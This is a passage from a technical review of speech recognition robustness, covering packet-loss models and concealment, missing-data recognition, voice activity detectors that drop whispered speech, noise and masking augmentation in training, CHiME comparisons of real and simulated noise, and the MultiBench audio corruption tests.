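The tester can thus set the loss rate and the burst length separately. The model's weakness is that the chance of leaving the loss state stays the same however long the burst has lasted, so very short bursts are always the most common. Yoma (2005) instead used a gamma distribution of burst lengths, which is more flexible and fitted observed packet losses substantially better. *An analysis of packet loss models for distributed speech recognition* (Milner and James, 2004) compared two-state and three-state models and checked them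 against error patterns from GSM phones and a wireless network. A third state can represent, for example, brief stretches of reception within a bad period.

Benchmarks for audio-language models still use the two-state version. *MRMAD* (2026) zeroes 30 ms packets at three severity levels, raising the chances of entering the loss state and of staying in it at each level. *TELEVAL* (2025), a test of models that hold spoken conversations in Chinese, uses the Gilbert model with loss rates from 10% to 50%.

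### Recognition over lossy networks

The phone systems for which Aurora-2 was built sent each 10 ms or so of speech to the server as a list of numbers called a feature vector. Milner and Semnani (2000), in *Robust speech recognition over IP networks*, found that sending these vectors directly made recognition much more robust than compressing the speech as for a phone call and computing the vectors at the other end, though packets were still lost with both methods.

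Researchers soon used the Aurora digits to measure how lost packets affected recognition. In *Robust speech recognition in burst-like packet loss*, a recogniser's accuracy on the digits fell from 99% on a perfect connection to 57% when half the packets were lost in bursts. James and Milner, in *Interleaving and Estimation of Lost Vectors for Robust Speech Recognition*, found that accuracy fell as more packets were lost and as the bursts grew longer. Similarly, Mayorga, Lamy and Besacier found that the word error rate for continuous French speech rose with the number of vectors in each lost packet.

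The receiver can fill a gap by repeating the last vector that arrived or by interpolating linearly between the vectors on either side. Suppose a frequency band stands at 50 dB before a gap of three vectors and at 30 dB after it. Repetition gives 50, 50, 50, 50, 30, and interpolation gives 50, 45, 40, 35, 30. Recognisers of the time also used the changes from one vector to the next, and repetition turns a smooth fall into no change followed by a sudden drop. In *Robust speech recognition over mobile and IP networks in burst-like packet loss*, interpolation did better than repetition on both digits and a large vocabulary. The best method there was maximum a-posteriori estimation, which picks the most probable values for the missing vectors given the received ones and the usual patterns of speech.

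At 50% loss, estimating the missing vectors raised the digit recogniser's accuracy from 57% to 77%, still far below 99%. A spoken digit lasts only a few hundred milliseconds, so a long burst of losses can remove one entirely, and in a random string it can't be inferred from the other digits.

James and Milner therefore also tried to prevent long gaps by interleaving, in which the phone sends the vectors in a shuffled order, for example 1, 5, 9, 13, 2, 6, 10, 14. If a burst destroys the first four sent, vectors 1, 5, 9 and 13 are lost, but each has intact neighbours. The share of vectors lost stays the same, but the gaps become short enough to repair. Interleaving adds delay, because the phone has to wait for vector 13 before it can send vector 2.

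### Telling the recogniser what is missing

A recogniser can leave lost values out of its calculation instead of guessing them, an approach known as missing-data recognition. This method is easiest to follow in the hidden Markov models of the period.

Such a model handles zeros very badly. As the first section described, a window of zeros puts every cell of the log-mel spectrogram at about −23. Suppose that in some band the silence state has a mean of −15 and a standard deviation of 2, while a vowel state has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The value −23 is 4 standard deviations from the silence mean and more than 13 from the vowel mean, so this one cell is about 10³⁵ times as likely under silence as under the vowel. If the speaker was in the middle of a vowel, good evidence from the neighbouring windows will not make up for that.

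The remedy is to calculate how probable each state would be if the missing cell could have had any value. The probabilities of all possible values add up to 1 for every state, so the cell contributes a factor of 1 to each and favours none of them. The choice of state then depends on the windows on either side and the order of sounds in the words in the recogniser's vocabulary. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of the lost speech, so it avoids the errors that a bad estimate would cause.

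Recognisers can treat background noise similarly. When noise masks a cell, the level of the speech underneath is unknown, but it was probably no higher than that of the mixture. The recogniser then adds up the probabilities of all values up to that level instead of all possible values.

These methods all depend on knowing which spectrogram cells to ignore. Lost network packets are easy to locate because packets carry sequence numbers. Cells masked by noise are much harder to find, and when a recorder drops samples and joins the audio on either side, there are no cells to mark.

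### Concealment and word accuracy

In an internet call, the receiving software hides missing packets from the listener. This is called packet loss concealment. The traditional method continues the pitch and spectrum of the last good packet, fades them out and replaces them with soft noise. Neural networks can generate a more convincing continuation. *INTERSPEECH 2022 Audio Deep Packet Loss Concealment Challenge* (Diener, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) describes a challenge Microsoft ran to compare these networks.

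The organisers took patterns of loss from real Microsoft Teams calls and applied them to ten-second clips of podcasts, setting each lost 20 ms packet to zero. The longest gaps lasted up to one second. Entrants had to restore 966 clips with no more than 20 ms of delay, so they could use almost no audio from after a gap to fill it. Half the score came from listeners, who rated each clip against the original from 0 (the same) down to −3 (much worse). The other half was word accuracy (one minus the word error rate), measured with Microsoft's speech recogniser.

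Concealment improved listeners' ratings far more than word accuracy. Listeners rated clips with zeros in the gaps at −1.23 and the winning system's output at −0.55, more than halfway back to the original. Word accuracy was 97% on the clean clips, 86% with zeros and 88% after the best systems, which recovered only two of the eleven points lost. One system that had more delay than the rules allowed got the highest listener rating, −0.28, but its word accuracy was about 85%, slightly below that of the clips with zeros. *Real-Time Packet Loss Concealment With Mixed Generative and Predictive Model* (2022) describes an entry that came first for word accuracy and second with the listeners.

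*The ICASSP 2024 Audio Deep Packet Loss Concealment Grand Challenge* (Diener, Branets and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder round than the previous one, with gaps of up to three seconds and clips that had lost more than 40% of their packets. Word accuracy was 98% on clean clips and 83% on the damaged ones. The best of nine systems raised accuracy on the damaged clips to 84%. One of the two joint winners raised listeners' overall rating from 2.37 to 3.49 (the clean clips got 4.01) but lowered word accuracy to 81%. Another system lowered it to 64%.

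A concealment system has no recording of what the speaker said during the gap, so it generates a plausible substitute. If the substitute is the wrong sound, it gives the recogniser clear evidence for the wrong word, whereas silence leaves the word uncertain. The recogniser also uses information about which words tend to follow which, so a short gap may not need to be repaired first.

### Gaps and current recognisers

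Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser, copes with short gaps remarkably well. Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UniPASE*, ran its large-v3 version on the validation clips of the 2024 challenge, before and after repair by their own neural network. On the clean clips its word error rate was 8.3%. On the damaged ones it was 18.1%, and the length of the longest gap made a great difference:

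| Longest gap in the clip | Error, zeros in the gaps | Error after repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 120 ms | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 120 to 500 ms | 16.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 to 1 second | 27.3% | 18.6% |
| 1 to 3 seconds | 32.8% | 28.3% |

Within every row, the challenge organisers chose equal numbers of clips at each level of loss, from under 10% to over 40%. The clips in the top row therefore lost roughly a quarter of their audio on average, in pieces of at most 120 ms, and Whisper made only about one more error per hundred words than it did on the clean set. The digit recogniser, by contrast, missed 43% of its digits at 50% loss, although the materials differ too much for a direct comparison. Modern recognisers have far more context to work with and may also have been trained on speech with gaps. Developers often blank out short stretches of the training speech, a technique called time masking,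 and the SpeechBrain code of Plantinga and colleagues can fill the stretches with white noise instead of zeros.

Errors rise steeply when gaps exceed 120 ms. For gaps of up to a second, repairing the audio with a neural network reduced the error rate from 27.3% to 18.6%, though the network could only infer the missing words from context or make the words around the gap easier to recognise. Other repair systems did worse: one reduced the overall error rate by 0.1 percentage points, and another raised it from 18.1% to 31.5% by generating speech with the wrong words.

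Part of Rong and colleagues' result comes from the missing-data idea. Their software divides the recording into 20 ms packets and marks a packet as lost if at least 99% of its samples have a magnitude below 0.0001. The network then receives, in place of each lost packet, a fixed vector that it has learned to treat as "missing". Removing this step from both training and use raised the character error rate from 12.8% to 16.8% on a separate set of recordings with many kinds of damage.

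There is little recent evidence on faults in the recorder itself. The challenges and the Whisper test all zeroed whole packets of 20 ms, and none of them removed single samples or closed up the gaps. The Kinect devices at the CHiME-6 dinner parties did close up their gaps, so Whisper's tolerance of short zero-filled gaps is only an indirect guide to how it would perform on those recordings. TELEVAL does not supply the missing evidence, because its robustness score averages packet loss with ten other kinds of damage, and packet loss appears separately only in a chart of the worst settings. MultiBench, a 2021 collection of tests for models that combine several kinds of data, applies both random and structured drop to audio, but mostly tests classifiers rather than recognisers. The calculation for scattered samples suggests that a recogniser that works with static at 10 dB should also work with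 one sample in ten missing, but none of the recogniser tests described here checked this prediction.

### Speech that never reaches the recogniser

Software also discards some audio deliberately. Many dictation apps run a voice activity detector, a small model that judges from moment to moment whether anyone is speaking, and send the recogniser only the parts labelled as speech. This saves computing and stops some recognisers from producing text during silence. When the detector misses speech, those words never reach the recogniser, and because the app closes the gap, nothing in the remaining audio shows that they are missing.

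In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in October and early November 2026. One speaker read 106 English messages, 73 in a quiet room, 17 with a fan running and 16 in a whisper. The researchers ran Whisper on their own server with each of two open detectors, Silero and TEN. In one setup, the detector only marked where to cut the recording into segments, and every sample still reached Whisper. In the other, it also discarded audio it classified as silence.

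They repeated the comparison on EARS, a collection in which 107 people read the same passage aloud and then whispered it in a soundproofed studio. The word error rates were:

| Setup | Quiet room, one speaker | Whispered, one speaker | Whispered, 107 speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silero cuts only | 8.3% | 10.1% | 11.5% |
| Silero discards audio | 8.0% | 51.4% | 38.3% |
| TEN cuts only | 7.8% | 10.2% | 9.5% |
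| TEN discards audio | 7.2% | 10.7% | 14.4% |

With normal speech in a quiet room the detectors did no harm, so a developer who tested only that would miss the problem. When Silero discarded audio from whispered speech, errors rose fivefold and 44.6% of the words were missing from the transcripts. The single speaker whispered only 16 messages, but the result held across the 107 speakers, of whom 62 had error rates of 20% or more when Silero discarded audio, compared with 20 when it did not. TEN's smaller rise on those speakers was within chance.

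The difference lies in what each detector counts as speech. The vocal cords do not vibrate during whispering. At its default threshold, Silero labelled 37% of the 32 ms windows in the whispered messages as speech, and TEN labelled 79%. Lowering Silero's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 still left an error rate of 41.1%. The app stopped sending audio after 544 ms without detected speech and resumed only when the detector found speech again, so several words could be lost if the detector missed a run of windows.

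Discarding audio did reduce the text Whisper produced when nobody was speaking. Of ten clips with no speech, Whisper produced text for six when it received all the audio, none when Silero discarded the silence and two when TEN did. TEN's tendency to keep more audio is also a drawback when other people are talking in the background. In such recordings, it labelled 97% of the windows as speech, against 80% for Silero, though the researchers did not test what Whisper wrote when it received that audio.

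Mansoor and colleagues, who work for a company that makes dictation software, found the same fault in their own installation of another recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, which had its own speech detection on the server. With the default settings, 32.2% of the whispered words were missing. Lowering the threshold and waiting longer before treating the speech as finished cut this to 5.7%, with no measurable harm to normal speech and no text on silence. Commercial services from Zoom and AssemblyAI left out 26% to 28% of the whispered words, and 21% to 26% after the researchers relaxed or switched off the detection of pauses and endings. The researchers counted the services' missing words as recognition errors because outsiders cannot tell whether a hosted service misrecognised the words or discarded them first.

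## Training on added noise and testing on real recordings, 2011 to 2020

Speech recognisers of the 1990s mostly coped with noise by removing it from the recording or by adjusting a model of clean speech to account for it. In the 2010s neural networks replaced earlier methods of classifying speech sounds, and they learned so much from noisy speech that developers began adding noise to the training recordings instead of removing it from users' recordings. This made it more important to know whether tests with software-added noise predict how well a recogniser will work on speech spoken in real noise.

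### Networks that learn from noisy speech

The first deep neural recognisers kept the chains of states from hidden Markov models and replaced only the bell-curve distributions attached to the states with a neural network. The network takes about eleven neighbouring windows of the spectrogram and outputs a probability for each of a few thousand states. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seltzer and colleagues, 2013) reports that this change cut the word error rate on recorded phone conversations from 23.6% to 17.0% at Microsoft.

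They also worked out why such networks tolerate small disturbances. Each unit outputs a value v between 0 and 1, and when its input changes slightly, its output changes by v(1 − v) times as much. That factor is never more than 0.25, and it is close to zero for a unit that is almost fully on or off, as most were. Nearly all the weights between layers were also small, so on average a small change in the sound shrinks at every layer, and two slightly different recordings of a word produce nearly the same values in the top layer.

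Large changes don't shrink in this way. Yu and colleagues trained a network on 269 hours of voice searches sampled at 16 kHz and tested it on searches reduced to 8 kHz, which left the top seven of its 29 frequency bands empty. The error rate was 27.5% on 16 kHz searches and 53.5% on 8 kHz ones. They then reduced 197 hours of the training speech to 8 kHz and trained the network again. The error rate fell to 29.3% on the 8 kHz searches and rose to 28.3% on the 16 kHz ones.

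In *An Investigation of Deep Neural Networks for Noise Robust Speech Recognition*, Seltzer, Yu and Wang (2013) tested a deep neural network on Aurora-4, a set of newspaper sentences with added noise. The network matched the best systems of the time without any explicit compensation for noise, while those systems relied on years of work on such compensation.

Geiger, Gemmeke and colleagues, in *Investigating NMF Speech Enhancement for Neural Network based Acoustic Models*, show how much of this depended on the training speech. They tested recognisers on 4,620 Aurora-4 sentences, most of them with one of six noises at 5 to 15 dB, and half of them recorded with unfamiliar microphones. The word error rates were:

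| Recogniser | Training speech | Clean test sentences | All test sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model with bell curves | Clean | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Older model with bell curves | Multi-condition | 8.5% | 19.0% |
| Deep neural network | Clean | 3.1% | 55.4% |
| Deep neural network | Multi-condition | 3.6% | 14.0% |

When trained on clean speech, the network did worse than the older model on the test as a whole. Multi-condition training cut the network's errors by three-quarters, and it lost only half a point on clean speech, while the older model lost more than three.

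Removing noise before recognition could now increase errors. When Geiger and colleagues cleaned the test sentences but not the training speech, the multi-condition network's error rate rose from 14.0% to 25.1%, because the cleaning left distortions that were absent from its training data. Cleaning both lowered the rate only slightly, to 13.1%. Li, Tsao and Sim (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *An investigation of spectral restoration algorithms for deep neural networks*, based on preliminary tests on the Aurora-2 digits. They found that a network trained on multi-condition speech learned to resist noise without prior cleaning, and they recommended cleaning the audio only for developers who had nothing but clean speech to train on.

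### Mixing noise at a random strength

Developers rarely have thousands of hours of transcribed speech from noisy places, so they make it. The usual procedure is:

1. Take a clean training clip and a random stretch, equally long, of a randomly chosen noise recording.
2. Draw an SNR at random. Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019), in *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, chose with equal probability among eight levels from −15 to 6 dB, in steps of 3 dB, and no noise at all.
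3. Scale the noise to that SNR with the testers' gain formula and add it to the speech.
4. If any sample now lies outside the range from −1 to 1, turn the whole mixture down. This leaves the SNR unchanged.
5. Keep the original transcript as the correct answer, and make a new random mixture the next time training reaches the clip.

If the speech has an RMS of 0.05 and the noise has an RMS of 0.02, a drawn signal-to-noise ratio of 6 dB gives a noise gain of 1.25, and one of −15 dB gives a gain of 14. Without the last step, the network would train on the same mixture every time it went through the speech.

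At the Chinese company Baidu, Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014) trained the *Deep Speech* recogniser with added noise on a large scale. A single network turned the spectrogram directly into letters, without a hidden Markov model or a list of speech sounds. The network went through more than 7,000 hours of speech 15 to 20 times, with fresh noise each time, so it trained on over 100,000 hours of different audio.

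"Deep Speech: Scaling up end-to-end speech recognition" (2014) measured the effect of added noise by comparing two networks, one trained on 5,000 hours of speech as recorded and the other on the same hours plus noisy versions. The test used 200 utterances from 10 people. Half were quiet, and half had background noise from places such as a crowded cafeteria, a sink where dishes were being washed, and a car in the rain. On the noisy half, the error rate was 28.7% for the network trained without added noise and 22.6% for the one trained with it. On the quiet half, the rates were 9.2% and 9.0%. A hundred noisy utterances is a small test, but their noise did not come from the software that made the training mixtures, so the gain carried over to sounds from outside the training process.

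Hannun and colleagues tried to avoid repeating noise, because if ten hours of noise recur throughout a thousand hours of speech, a network can memorise the noise and subtract it, learning nothing about noise in general. A thousand hours of unique noise is hard to find, so they overlaid many short clips from public videos. The combined noise can sound unlike any real place, so they rejected clips whose average power in any frequency band was far from that of real noisy recordings.

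Most researchers did not have Baidu's resources, so a free collection helped. *MUSAN* (Snyder, Chen and Povey, 2015) contains 109 hours of audio that anyone may reuse, even commercially: 60 hours of speech, about 42 of music, and 929 noise files totalling about six hours. The noises range from dial tones and fax machines to thunder, footsteps and murmuring crowds. Six hours of noise is less than the amount that worried Hannun and colleagues. If it were spread over 5,000 hours of speech, each second would recur more than 800 times, so much of the variety would have to come from choosing stretches and SNRs at random.

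MUSAN became a common source of noise for mixing with speech, but Snyder and colleagues built it for another purpose and did not measure word errors. They used it to train a detector that separates speech from music and noise, and put the detector in front of a speaker identification system. With ten seconds of speech, this cut the system's equal error rate from 6.52% to 5.01%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. This result supports using MUSAN to train a detector, but is little evidence of how much it helps a speech recogniser.

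### Masking instead of noise

A different kind of damage turned out to be just as useful in training, and it needs no noise recordings. Park, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *SpecAugment*, blanked out parts of the log-mel spectrogram at random:

- Frequency masking picks a width between 0 and 27 bands, out of 80, and blanks that many neighbouring bands for the whole clip.
- Time masking picks a width between 0 and 100 columns, about a second at the usual spacing, and blanks them in every band.
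- Time warping stretches one part of the clip slightly and squeezes the other.

The blanked cells get the value zero, which is the average level because the spectrograms are shifted to have a mean of zero. A run of zero samples would produce −23, a much more extreme value.

On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the largest network trained without masking or warping had an error rate of 4.1% on the easier test set and 12.5% on the harder one. With two frequency masks and two time masks per clip, the rates were 2.8% and 6.8%. A smaller network with one mask of each kind had an error rate of 10.0% on the harder set. Leaving out either mask raised it to about 11%, and leaving out the warping raised it to 10.1%.

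These gains are on ordinary readings without added noise. Park and colleagues attribute them to reduced overfitting. The masks stop a large network from fitting its training speech too closely, which makes it possible to use a larger network and train it for longer. They designed the masks to resemble the loss of a frequency range or a stretch of speech, but did not test recordings with such losses.

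Several of the same researchers, who worked at Google, then compared masking with added noise on the company's own data. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets*, trained the same recogniser on several versions of the speech. For the noisy version, a simulator placed each speaker in a virtual room with random dimensions, echo, microphone positions and SNR. One of the test sets consisted of voice searches that had been through this same simulator. The word error rates were:

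| Training speech | Voice search | Voice search, simulated noise | Telephone | YouTube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 6.7% | 14.3% | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| Simulated noise | 6.6% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| Clean with masks | 6.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| 80% masked, 20% simulated noise | 6.3% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

Training on simulated noise cut errors by a third on the simulated test, far more than masking did. On real voice searches it gained only a tenth of a point, and on YouTube it made results slightly worse. Masking beat it on all the natural test sets. Some of this is probably because real voice searches are often quiet, and simulated noise did help a lot on telephone speech. Even so, the simulated test overstated the benefit of training on noise, because the same simulator produced both the training and test data. Training on a mix of noisy speech and masked speech gave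 nearly the best result on every test set, but applying masks to the noisy speech itself gave worse results on searches and telephone calls than noise alone.

### What a mixture leaves out

Adding noise by software is cheap, and the tester knows the exact SNR and can repeat the test years later. The tester can also change the noise while the voice stays the same, so any extra errors come from the noise. Ravanelli, Svaizer and Omologo, in *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition*, argue that good simulation lets researchers train and compare methods in many kinds of room without the labour of recording in each.

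Real noisy recordings are more awkward to test on than recordings with added noise. Barker, Marxer and colleagues (2016) concede in *The Third 'CHIME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* that the difficulty of real recordings is hard to control or describe fully. If a recogniser fails on one, the cause may be the noise, the echo, the talker or a faulty microphone, and it is often several of these at once.

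The argument for testing on real recordings despite their problems is that users' recordings have the same problems. Ribas, Vincent and Calvo, in *A Study of Speech Distortion Conditions in Real Scenarios*, call for tests beyond artificial laboratory conditions and complain that researchers rarely discuss what real recordings are like. When noise is simply added to clean speech, the echo is missing or wrong, the microphones always work, and the speaker was talking in a quiet room.

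People involuntarily change their voices in noise, which is called the Lombard effect. They speak louder and at a higher pitch, lengthen their vowels, and shift the resonances that distinguish vowels. To capture this, Hannun and colleagues played loud noise through headphones to some of the people who recorded their training speech. The microphone picked up the raised voice without the noise, and they could add their own noise afterwards.

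Ma and colleagues measured how the raised voices people use in noise affect a recogniser. They recorded 54 people, who each read 50 short commands in quiet and 50 with noise at 80 dB in their headphones. They added babble to both sets and trained a network on the quiet-room voices only, which is the usual practice. At SNRs above −3 dB, the network had a lower error rate on quiet-room voices with added babble, the usual test, than on raised voices with the same babble, but below −3 dB it had a higher one. The pattern remained after they scaled the raised voices to the same energy as the others, so loudness does not explain all of it.

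A developer can't correct for this bias by adding a few points to every result, because its direction changes with the noise level. Training on raised voices is a better remedy, and it clearly lowered the error on them. The commands had only six words each and came from a tiny vocabulary, so the −3 dB crossover may well be at a different level for ordinary speech.

### The same sentences in real and simulated noise

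The CHiME challenges, a series of public contests in noisy speech recognition that began in 2011, provided the most direct comparison of added noise and real recordings. *The third 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (Barker, Marxer and colleagues, 2015) describes CHiME-3, in which people talked to a tablet with six microphones. Twelve Americans read newspaper sentences aloud on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and at street junctions, with the tablet 20 to 50 cm from their mouths.

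For each real sentence in the development and test sets, the organisers also made a simulated twin. Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, explain how:

1. A seventh microphone close to the mouth records the sentence along with the tablet.
2. Software filters the close recording until it matches the speech in each tablet microphone as well as possible, and subtracts it. What remains is an estimate of the noise.
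3. The talker reads the same sentence in a soundproof booth.
4. Software tracks where the talker's mouth was in the real recording and delays the booth speech by the time sound would take to travel from there to each microphone.
5. It adds the estimated noise at the SNR of the real recording.

The two versions therefore have the same words, noise and SNR. The voice differs because the talker did not have to raise it in the booth. The simulation also left out reflections of the speech, differences between the microphones and occasional microphone failures.

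The organisers' baseline network, which used one microphone, got 33.4% of the words wrong on the real test sentences and 21.5% on the simulated ones. On the development sentences, from other talkers, it got 16.1% and 14.3% wrong. Vincent and colleagues attributed the large gap in the test set mostly to its talkers, who were harder to understand in noise than in the booth. The development talkers were about equally clear in both. With so few people in each set, the size of the gap depended heavily on who they were.

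Absolute error rates on mixtures were thus a poor guide to those on real recordings. Vincent and colleagues did not expect otherwise, because nobody says a sentence the same way twice. They asked instead whether an improvement on simulated speech predicts an improvement on real speech, and for most methods it did. One team tried five increasingly elaborate neural networks, which ranked in the same order on both kinds of speech. From the first network to the last, errors fell by 20% on the real test sentences (from 23.1% to 18.5%) and by 23% on the simulated ones (from 16.7% to 12.8%).

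Simulated speech also worked well for training. When one team removed all the real sentences from its training data and kept the simulated ones, its errors rose by only 3% to 4% relative to their previous level. The training noise did not have to match the test noise closely either. Vincent and colleagues trained networks on three of the four environments and tested them on the fourth. Compared with training on the same amount of speech from all four, this raised the error rate by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points, with the largest increase on the bus.

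### Where simulation misled

Simulation failed badly for one way of combining the microphones. Beamforming strengthens sound from the talker's direction relative to sound from elsewhere. These are the error rates of an older recogniser on the development sentences, before and after three kinds of beamforming:

| Method | Simulated speech | Real speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No beamforming | 18.7% | 18.7% |
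| MVDR | 10.8% | 18.2% |
| Multichannel alignment | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| Delay-and-sum | 14.5% | 12.4% |

MVDR (minimum variance distortionless response) was the best of the three methods on simulated speech but the worst on real speech, where it was barely better than no processing. It combines the microphone signals to let through as little power as possible while leaving sound from the talker's direction unchanged. In the simulation, the speech comes from exactly one direction. Around a real tablet, it also bounces off nearby surfaces, and these reflections shift its apparent direction by a different amount at each frequency. Part of the speech then no longer appears to come from the talker's direction, so MVDR cancels it as if it were noise.

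Delay-and-sum lines up the recordings and adds them, so a small error in direction has little effect. Multichannel alignment uses the recordings themselves to estimate how the signal at each microphone relates to the others, which takes reflections into account. The team that won CHiME-3 used a version of MVDR that also relied on such estimates, and it did about equally well on real and simulated speech. The misleading results came from combining a method that relies on exact geometry with a simulation in which the geometry was perfect.

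The missing echo in simulated speech could also make a good method look bad. Several teams tried removing echo from the recordings, which helped on real speech but made little difference or did harm on simulated speech, where there was no echo to remove. *Dereverberation of Autoregressive Envelopes for Far-field Speech Recognition* (2021), which compares several echo removers on CHiME-3, has a later example. One existing method cut the error on real test sentences from 14.0% to 13.4% but raised it on simulated ones from 9.7% to 13.3%. The basic form of the paper's own method cut the error by about a point on real speech and did not improve it on simulated speech. Six years after the challenge, the baseline error was still more than four points higher on real speech than on simulated speech.

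Networks that clean the audio posed another problem, because they need a clean version of each noisy recording as a training target. Simulated speech comes with one, but for real speech, software has to estimate it from the close microphone, and the estimate is somewhat noisy. Vincent and colleagues got the best results on real test sentences, an error of 22.2%, with a cleaning network trained only on real speech. Adding the much larger simulated set, with its perfect targets, raised the error to 26.3%. Replacing the perfect targets with estimated ones lowered it to 23.9%, so more of the harm came from the mismatch in the targets than from the simulated noise.

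Barker and colleagues (2016) report that the best of the 26 entries cut the error on the real test sentences from 33.4% to 5.8%. It did this by rebuilding every stage of the baseline.

Vincent and colleagues then reused the recordings for CHiME-4 with fewer microphones. They supplied a much stronger baseline for each track, which had these error rates:

| Microphones allowed | Test, real | Test, simulated | Development, real | Development, simulated |
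| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 23.7% | 20.8% | 11.6% | 13.0% |
| Two | 16.6% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 9.5% |
| Six | 11.5% | 10.9% | 5.8% | 6.8% |

Real speech was harder to recognize than simulated speech for the test talkers but easier for the development talkers, regardless of the number of microphones. Going from six microphones to one doubled the error, a much larger effect than the choice between real and simulated noise.

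CHiME-4 uses real recordings, but it is less informative about faulty equipment. In the tracks with one and two microphones, the organisers chose microphones that had not failed for each sentence.

### Dinner parties

In both of these challenges, people read prepared sentences to a device in front of them. *The fifth 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (Barker, Watanabe and colleagues, 2018) replaced these readings with recordings of dinner parties in real homes. CHiME-6 reused the recordings after its organisers had located the samples that the Kinects had dropped. The recordings combine kitchen noise, overlapping and distant voices, echo and missing blocks of audio.

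The party recordings have no simulated counterparts, because four friends can't repeat two hours of overlapping conversation in a booth. They are a good test of a whole system, but without such counterparts there is no way to separate the share of errors caused by noise from the share caused by overlap or distance.

Recordings from close microphones can still supply training speech. *Generating Training Targets for Real-World Speech Enhancement via Close-to-Distant Microphone Projection* (2026) describes a cleaning network trained only on real CHiME-6 recordings, with targets derived from the close microphones, much as CHiME-3 had estimated its clean speech. The network was also tested on recordings from the later CHiME-8 challenge, which cover several other settings. In most of them it did slightly better than guided source separation, a standard method that needs no training. It did worse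 in one setting, Mixer6, probably because the distant microphones there were laid out very differently. Training on real recordings avoids the artificial features of mixed speech and noise, but it fits the network to the rooms and devices in those recordings.

Current recognisers have been tested this way less often. Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, tested several of them, including versions of Whisper, in English, Italian and German, with white noise and with noise recorded in offices, cafés and traffic. Larger models generally performed better. The speech came from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud for other purposes, so none of the speakers was trying to be heard over the noise. By CHiME-3's definition, this is simulated speech. The paired real and simulated recordings in CHiME-3 are still more direct evidence,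 but they date from when recognisers were trained on a tiny fraction of the speech used today. It is not clear whether the gap between real and simulated noise has shrunk since then.

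## The 2021 MultiBench tests for recorder faults

The CHiME organisers made their tests more realistic by recording people in noisy places. Testers in the rest of machine learning mostly damaged existing test sets by formula and published the method, so anyone could repeat the test on a new model without recording anything. In 2021 this practice reached models that combine sound with other inputs. MultiBench, a large collection of tests for such models, includes three audio tests that imitate faults its description attributes to the recording device.

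### Damaging a test set by formula

Speech researchers had used the Aurora recipes since 2000, but these covered little besides added noise. A more general collection came from music analysis in 2013, when Matthias Mauch and Sebastian Ewert presented the *Audio Degradation Toolbox*, a set of Matlab functions from Queen Mary, University of London, at a conference. The toolbox has eleven kinds of damage, which users can chain together. Two of them, adding noise and adding another sound, correspond to static and background noise. Others imitate the flattened peaks of a recording that was too loud, the echo of a room, MP3 compression and the wavering speed of an old tape machine, but none of the eleven drops samples.

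When the toolbox changes a recording, it also updates the correct answers to match. If it speeds a song up by 5%, for example, a beat at 60 seconds moves to about 57 seconds, so a beat tracker that reports 57 is right. A tester who cuts dropped samples out of a recording also has to update any times in the answers.

Corruption tests became standard in machine learning through work on images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of damage, including Gaussian noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, the usual test for image classifiers. They applied each kind at five severity levels, making 75 damaged copies of the test set. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the test would measure how well a model handles damage absent from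 its training data.

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each network by its errors on the damaged photographs, compared with those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. They also computed a version that first subtracts each network's errors on clean photographs, to measure only the errors added by the damage. Newer networks made far fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images, but the damage added about as many errors for them as for AlexNet. MultiBench makes the same distinction for audio.

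### The three audio tests

*MULTIBENCH* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), published in the datasets and benchmarks track of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, brought together 15 datasets from fields including medicine, robotics and finance, and 20 methods for combining several types of input in one model. Seven of the datasets include audio. In four of those, the model receives the words, face and voice of a person talking on video, and judges something like the speaker's mood.

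The robustness tests train each model on clean data and damage only the test data, at levels from 0 (no noise) to 1 (complete noise). An appendix explains what the damage to audio should represent. It attributes audio noise primarily to "imperfections in the recording device" and names three effects: the device adds static Gaussian noise to the waveform, picks up background noise, and drops single time steps or runs of them. It then defines three tests, all of which use a parameter p:

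1. White noise: to a segment of N values, add N random numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation p.
2. Random drop: drop the value at a random time step with probability p.
3. Structured drop: given a time step t, drop m consecutive time steps, at least one of which has a nonzero signal, with probability p.

The appendix describes background noise just before its list of tests, but the list has no test for it. Such a test would need recordings of noise and a rule for mixing them in, and the appendix gives neither.

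The text's description of static also differs from the formula. In the text, the device adds noise "at random time steps", which would sound like the crackle of a loose connector. The formula adds a random number to every value, which gives a steady hiss.

The larger problem is p, which is a noise level in the white noise test and a probability in the other two. If the tests damage a waveform on the usual scale of −1 to 1, the same p gives very different SNRs:

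| p | Random drop | White noise, speech with RMS 0.20 | White noise, speech with RMS 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 20 dB | 26 dB | 14 dB |
| 0.1 | 9.5 dB | 6 dB | −6 dB |
| 0.5 | 0 dB | −8 dB | −20 dB |
| 1 | nothing left | −14 dB | −26 dB |

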